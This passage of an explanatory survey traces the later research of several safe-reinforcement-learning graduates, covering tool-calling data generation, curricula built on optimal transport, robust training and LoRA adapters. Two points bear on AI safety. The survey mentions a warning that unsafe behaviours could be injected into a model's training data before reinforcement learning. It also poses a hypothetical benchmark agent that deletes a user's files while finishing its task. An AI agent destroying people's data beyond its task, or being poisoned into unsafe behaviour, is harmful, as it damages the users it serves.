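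Some of these users reject the assumption in Liu's work that someone can write down the cost of every action. Haroon and Fleming replace the cost function with judgements about which of two short clips looks safer, plus 200 yes-or-no labels on whole episodes. Their certificate covers the share of unsafe episodes in the training data but guarantees nothing about the finished policy. Seo and colleagues use two sets of demonstrations, one from careful operators and one from fast ones. Their policy copies the fast operators as closely as it can while staying within what the careful ones did.

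This objection is stronger outside robotics, because a cost function for bad chatbot answers is much harder to write than one for collisions in a simulator.

### Liu's work on language-model agents

At Salesforce, Liu turned to language models that act by calling software functions, such as a function that looks up a flight. *APIGen* (2024) describes a system that produces training examples for such models. The system gives a language model some functions and a few sample exchanges, and the model writes new user requests along with the function calls that should answer them.

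Many of these examples are wrong, so APIGen checks them in three stages. It first discards any call with the wrong format or invalid arguments. It then runs the remaining calls and discards those that fail. Finally, another language model judges whether the results answer the request. Only this last stage could catch a valid call that returns the wrong information, such as the weather in Paris, France, when the request was for Paris, Texas.

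The data helped train xLAM, Salesforce's family of "large action models", which are language models tuned to choose functions and fill in their arguments. The 2024 versions ranged from about one billion parameters to a mixture of eight 22-billion-parameter networks.

*UserRL* (2025) returns to reinforcement learning, providing eight simulated settings in which an agent has to work with a user over several turns, for instance by asking about preferences the user hasn't mentioned. Liu and his co-authors report that agents needed to imitate good conversations before reinforcement learning could improve them much, that scoring the conversation as a whole worked better than finely grading each turn, and that language models could play the users well enough for training at scale. The trained agents also did better with real people in some evaluations, though the usefulness of simulated users, like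 that of simulated drivers, depends on how realistic they are.

None of this work measures a cost separately from the reward and sets a limit on it. APIGen's filter comes closest, because it resembles training a robot only on its safe episodes. But the filter checks whether a call is correct, and a correct call can carry out a harmful request. The bibliography site CSAuthors also lists *xRouter* among Liu's 2025 papers. The system chooses which language model should handle a request, and its cost is the price of running the models, which it subtracts from the reward. Safe reinforcement learning was meant to replace this single-score approach.

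After the move, Liu continued to work on reinforcement learning, but mostly without the safety constraints. This fits his view that, according to Salesforce, reinforcement learning is a "fundamental philosophical framework" for understanding and building intelligent agents.

His later work with the lab follows the same pattern. *Behavior Injection* (2025), which he wrote with Zhao, Cen and Yao, is about why some language models improve more than others under GRPO. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers fail or all succeed, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

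The remedy is to add examples of useful behaviours to the model's training data before reinforcement learning starts. Examples of a model reviewing its own work led it to try more varied answers, while examples of breaking a problem into subgoals helped it make better use of its existing knowledge. The conclusion includes a safety warning that someone could inject unsafe behaviours in the same way.

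### Xu's work on unfamiliar tasks

Liu's attacks changed only the robot's readings, whereas Mengdi Xu worked on cases where the world itself has changed and the readings are accurate.

In *Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (2020), Xu, Ding and colleagues considered a robot that gets no signal when its task changes. A car, for example, might drive from dry road onto ice and back. A single model trained on all the data would fail to separate the two surfaces, and a model trained only on recent data would lose what it had learned about dry road.

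Their system keeps a separate model for each kind of condition. Each is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts what will happen next and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. After every observation, the system calculates how well each model would have predicted it and how likely it is that none of them applies. It also assumes that conditions usually persist from one moment to the next.

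Suppose the car has models for dry and wet roads, and it brakes on ice for the first time. These are made-up numbers:

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Likelihood of the observed skid | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still dry | 90% | 0.001 | 23% |
| Now wet | 5% | 0.01 | 13% |
| Something new | 5% | 0.05 | 64% |

The system would start a third model and use it to plan the next actions. When the car leaves the ice, the dry-road model again predicts best, and the system returns to it without relearning. The mixture is called "infinite" because nobody fixes the number of models in advance. The system did better than the alternatives in tests on control problems with changing physics and on several driving scenarios.

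The delay is the safety problem because the car has to skid before it can recognise ice, and until then it plans with the wrong model.

*Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (2023) covers the period when the robot is still uncertain what kind of task it faces. Xu and her co-authors, including Huang, Lam and Li, sort tasks into groups, and the robot keeps updating its estimate of which group it faces. It then acts in a way that allows for a limited error in that estimate.

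Suppose a car estimates that a nearby driver is 80% likely to be the yielding type and 20% likely to be aggressive. Merging is worth 10 with a yielding driver and −20 with an aggressive one, while waiting is worth 1. Merging is worth 4 on average, so a car that relies on this estimate merges. A car that plans for the worst driver always waits, which is the overcautious behaviour Xu and her co-authors wanted to avoid. Their method instead plans for the worst case within a margin of error around the estimate. If the estimate could be off by 5 percentage points, merging is still worth at least 2.5, and the car merges. If it could be off by 20 points, merging could be worth as little as −2, and the car waits.

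In simulated control tasks and a football game, the method held up better than standard robust training when the robot's beliefs were inaccurate. Someone still has to decide how wrong the belief might be, and as the example shows, that decision can determine what the car does. The method also has no cost separate from the reward. It treats a crash as a very low reward, so enough quick merges could in principle make up for one. Liu's formulation forbids that tradeoff once the average cost reaches the limit.

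Xu's last big project at the lab relied much less on this kind of mathematics. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023), which she wrote with Huang, Zhao and researchers at Google DeepMind among others, presents RoboTool. It takes a written instruction and a description of the scene, and a language model handles them in four roles:

1. The analyser picks out the facts that matter, such as a gap too wide for the robot to step over.
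2. The planner chooses a sequence of skills the robot already has.
3. The calculator works out numbers such as target positions.
4. The coder turns the plan into a program that runs the robot.

In one task, a four-legged robot crossed from one sofa to another by pushing a surfboard across the gap to use as a bridge. In another, a robot arm used a hammer to pull a carton of milk within reach. The constraints RoboTool reasons about are physical limits on what the robot can do, such as the length of its arm. Limits on what it *should* do would have to come from the instruction or the language model's own judgement, and RoboTool has no measure of violations to show when that judgement has failed.

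## Optimal transport for training sequences and robust classifiers: Peide Huang and Jiacheng Zhu

While Xu's robots adapted to new conditions after encountering them, Huang and Zhu tried to prepare a learner in advance by training it on conditions between familiar ones and those it would face. Both used optimal transport to define "between".

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one probability distribution onto another at the least total cost. Each distribution can be pictured as a pile of sand. A transport plan γ gives the amount of sand that goes from each point x in the first pile to each point y in the second, and a grain costs more to move the further it travels. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions μ and ν comes from the cheapest plan:

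W_p(μ, ν) = (min over γ of Σ d(x, y)^p × γ(x, y))^(1/p)

Here d(x, y) is the distance from x to y, and p is usually 1 or 2. For continuous distributions the sum becomes an integral.

The optimal plan also defines the distributions in between. If every grain stops a fraction t of the way to its destination, the sand forms a new pile, and the piles for all values of t make up a path called the Wasserstein geodesic.

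Suppose each training task has a difficulty score. Easy tasks follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1²), and the target tasks follow N(10, 2²). With p = 2, the optimal transport plan moves a task from difficulty x to 10 + 2x. The halfway point is 5 + 1.5x, so the halfway distribution is N(5, 1.5²).

Mixing the two instead, with half the tasks drawn from each, also gives an average difficulty of 5, but only about 3% of the tasks score between 3 and 7, compared with 82% under transport. A learner that has mastered the easy tasks would still spend half its time on them and most of the rest on tasks it can't do.

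### Huang's curriculum

A robot that earns reward only when it reaches the exit of a maze may never get there by chance, and then it learns nothing. Curriculum reinforcement learning starts it near the exit and moves the start back as it improves. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation*, used the geodesic to decide what comes next. Their algorithm, GRADIENT, works as follows:

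1. Engineers supply a distribution of easy tasks, a distribution of target tasks, and a step size Δα.
2. The program computes the distribution a fraction α of the way along the geodesic, starting at α = 0.
3. It trains the policy on tasks from that distribution until the reward passes a threshold.
4. It raises α by Δα and repeats, until α = 1.

With a step of 0.1, the example above would go from N(0, 1²) to N(1, 1.1²), then N(2, 1.2²), and so on.

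The path depends on how the program measures distance between tasks. Two starting points on either side of a wall are close on the map but may be many moves apart. Huang and colleagues therefore follow a policy from each start and add the difference in immediate reward to a discounted distance between the situations that follow. They calculated this exactly for their maze, but they used the best possible policy, which means they had already solved the maze. They acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. In two larger tests they used straight-line distance.

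They also prove a bound on how much a policy loses when it moves up a stage:

V(best policy for stage k+1) − V(best policy for stage k) ≤ m × Δα × W(μ, ν)

V is the expected reward on the tasks of stage k+1, m is a constant that depends on the problem, and W(μ, ν) is the distance from the easy tasks to the target. A small enough step therefore guarantees a small loss.

The proof assumes that tasks have the same physics and rewards and differ only in where the robot starts. It also assumes that actions have fully predictable results and that, in unfamiliar places, a fixed share of actions leads back towards familiar ones. Huang and colleagues call the first assumption restrictive and the others general, though few real robots' actions have fully predictable results.

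The bound also does not show that a curriculum saves time. Halving the step halves the possible loss at each stage but doubles the number of stages. In the maze, smaller steps made learning slightly slower.

Huang and colleagues report learning curves instead of final scores, based on three training runs and 30 test episodes:

- **Maze, 51 possible starting points.** GRADIENT learned faster than every rival with steps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A policy that trained only on the target starts learned nothing. Choosing starts at random worked better than mixing easy and target starts, as the difficulty example would suggest.
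- **Steering through a gap in a wall.** The easy gaps averaged 4.25 units wide, and the target gap was 0.5 wide and off to one side. GRADIENT reached the same final performance as SPDL, an earlier method that shifts a bell curve of tasks towards the target, but got there sooner.
- **Pushing a box with a robot arm.** The target positions lay on a half-circle, which a bell curve fits badly. Here GRADIENT learned faster than SPDL and also finished with a higher reward.

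The last two tests describe each task with only two numbers, because transport becomes hard to compute with many more. All three tests measure how well and how quickly the learner does its task, but none measures safety separately. Another group published a similar method, CURROT, at about the same time.

### Robust training as a game

Huang's other 2022 method lets an opponent choose the practice situations. In ordinary adversarial training, the opponent earns reward whenever the learner loses it, so its best move may be to make the task impossible. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) saw this happen when they trained a simulated car to merge onto a motorway. The opponent controlled another car, and after about 20 rounds it had learned to block the main lane, so the learner could only drive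 to the end of the ramp and crash.

They replaced this with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The driving policy is the leader, and its training takes the opponent's likely response into account. The opponent's goal also changes, to

α × (−learner's reward) + (1 − α) × (best reward possible in that situation)

A third policy, trained in the same situation, estimates the best possible reward. (This α is a weight and is unrelated to the α in GRADIENT.) If α is 0.5, an opponent that blocks the lane scores 0, because nobody can earn anything. If the opponent leaves a narrow gap that earns the learner 2 and an expert 10, it scores 4. The opponent therefore does better by creating situations that are hard but solvable.

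The car trained this way learned to enter the middle lane and continue directly into the leftmost one. It earned more reward than cars trained with the ordinary opponent or with no opponent, across a range of aggressiveness in the other car. In a second test, on a lunar lander with delayed controls, weights of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 made the policy overcautious and 0 left it fragile. The exact calculation needs a table of second derivatives that grows with the square of the number of policy parameters, so it suits small networks.

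### Zhu's augmentation between classes

Zhu, a co-author of the curriculum paper, applied the same geodesics to image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, including Bo Li, tried to prevent this in *Interpolation for Robust Learning* (2023) by adding training images interpolated between the classes.

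Their program treats the cats and the dogs as two distributions. A neural network first reduces each image to a short list of numbers. The program then finds how to move the cats onto the dogs with the least total movement, moves them part of the way, and turns the results back into images with blended labels. It tries several distances along the path and keeps the images that the classifier handles worst. Training also penalizes sudden jumps in the error along the path.

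Mixup, an older method, blends random pairs of images, so it might combine a sleeping black cat with a running white dog. Optimal transport tends to pair similar images.

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues report improvements of up to 7.7% in certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and 16.8% in measured robustness on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. These appear to be relative gains, not percentage points. The 16.8% figure also seems to belong to a different dataset, since in the body of the paper they give it for a reduced version of ImageNet and give 22.4% for CIFAR-100.

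The 22.4% is a relative gain. Under attack, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 54.9% with Zhu's method, about 10 percentage points higher than the 44.8% with AugMix, the best of the six alternatives. The attack, FGSM, changes the image in a single step and is fairly weak. Against a stronger, multi-step attack on handwritten digits, adding Zhu's method to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 82.7%.

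The 7.7% most likely comes from a comparison with SmoothMix, a rival training method, in which certified accuracy rose from 18.1% to 19.5%, or 1.4 points. The same comparison at other radii, with the noise level at 0.5, gives these certified accuracies:

| Radius | SmoothMix | Zhu's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| 0.5 | 49.2% | 45.6% |
| 1.0 | 34.5% | 35.2% |
| 1.5 | 23.5% | 25.7% |
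| 1.75 | 18.1% | 19.5% |

The method gains accuracy at large radii but loses almost 10 points at radius 0. Zhu and colleagues write that it has the highest accuracy from radius 0.5 upwards at this noise level, but in their own figures it beats all the other methods only from 1.25.

These numbers rely on randomized smoothing, an existing certification technique. The program makes 100,000 noisy copies of an image, classifies each one, and takes the most common answer. It then uses the vote to calculate, with at least 99.9% confidence, a radius within which no change to the pixels can alter that answer. An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius 1.75 if the answer is right and its radius is at least 1.75.

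A change of size 1.75, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about 3% of its full range. The certificate covers every change up to that total size, including one concentrated in a few pixels. It applies to one image at a time and doesn't cover larger changes, such as rotating the picture or adding thick fog. Zhu's training makes the radius larger for some images but isn't part of the guarantee.

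Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem of their own: for two classes that form bell curves of equal spread, the method very likely does not increase robust error if enough data is added. They conclude from it that added points help more when they stay close to their original class, which seems at odds with a program that looks for the hardest points on the path.

### Huang's work at Apple

At the lab, Huang also worked with Ding on CaDRE, which generates dangerous driving scenarios. At Apple, he turned to robot hands. Robots can learn manual skills by imitating recorded examples, but a person usually has to steer a real robot through each task to make the recordings. For *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead recorded people wearing Apple Vision Pro headsets, which filmed what the wearers saw and tracked 25 joints in each of their hands.

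The dataset contains 829 hours of video, with 338,000 demonstrations of 194 tabletop tasks such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. DROID, a well-known dataset that people recorded by controlling robots, has 76,000 demonstrations of 86 tasks.

Hoque and colleagues call their approach "passively scalable" because people who wear headsets or smart glasses could one day produce such data during daily life. For EgoDex itself, however, participants deliberately performed set tasks, paused the recording between attempts, and wrote descriptions of what they had done.

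Hoque and colleagues then trained models to predict where a person's wrists and fingertips would go next. A model that makes one fixed prediction for each input was off by 4.5 cm on average. Two models of the same design that can generate varied predictions did worse on a single try, at 5.2 and 5.3 cm, but their best of ten tries was off by 4.0 and 4.1 cm. Picking the best try requires knowing the right answer, which a working robot doesn't know. The tests also involve only human movements, so they don't show how well a robot would perform after training on the data.

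*T-Rex* (2026), a paper on robot hands that react to touch, cites EgoDex, which was by then an ICLR conference paper. The citation shows that other roboticists know of EgoDex, but not that they have trained anything on it.

Huang's other two Apple projects were about expressive movement. EMOTION generates gestures for humanoid robots, and ELEGNT aims to make a non-humanoid robot's movements both useful and expressive. This work is no longer about safety. Huang lists no papers from Google DeepMind, where he works now.

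### Zhu's work on language models

At MIT, Zhu turned to the resources needed to adapt large models. The usual way to reduce them is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a layer's original weights W unchanged and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the layer itself.

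Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, found that matrix A picks out features of the input and matrix B uses them to produce the output. Training B matters more, and a random, untrained A should work nearly as well as a trained one. Leaving A untrained halves the number of trained weights in the example again, to 32,768. Zhu and colleagues also show that training only B gives a better theoretical bound on how well the model handles new data. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) further develops the theory of training only B with a random A.

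A company might keep thousands of adapters for one model, one for each customer or task. *Compress then Serve* (2024), which Zhu co-wrote, reduces the storage they need by compressing them together. In a test with 500 adapters, compressing all of them as one group required a rank of 256 to reach an average score of 78.2 over ten tasks. Sorting them into 25 clusters gave 78.5 with a rank of 16. Both LoRA papers are about efficiency, not safety.

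Zhu is also part of the large team behind Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks such as compiling code and repairing a broken system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), it has become the standard benchmark for agents that work in a terminal. Each of its 89 tasks has a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a worked solution, and automatic tests that check whether the agent succeeded.

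*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, using the benchmark's standard agent software, completed 21 of a subset of 36 tasks (58%) in June 2026. Newer models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) criticizes such benchmarks because their tasks often differ from developers' everyday work, so a high score may not carry over to that work. The score is also an incomplete measure of safety, because it reflects only whether the agent finished the job. An agent that deleted someone's files along the way would lose marks only if a test happened to check for them.

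### MoDoMoDo

Ding, Liu, Xu and Zhu wrote the data-mixing paper, *MoDoMoDo* (2025), without Zhao. Reinforcement learning for models that handle both images and text draws on several datasets, and training on more of one can make a model worse at another. The team trained models on different mixtures, fitted a simple formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and used it to choose a better mixture. On benchmarks unlike the training data, this mixture improved accuracy by about 5% on average compared with using equal shares of each dataset.

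Huang's curriculum work dealt with a similar question about what a learner should practise on. But MoDoMoDo mixes whole datasets in fixed proportions instead of using optimal transport, and it aims to improve general reasoning rather than safety.

The author list is good evidence that the graduates kept working together after leaving the lab. Zhu lists himself last, a position that in this field often goes to the senior researcher. None of the graduates' doctoral methods was designed to solve the problem the paper addresses.
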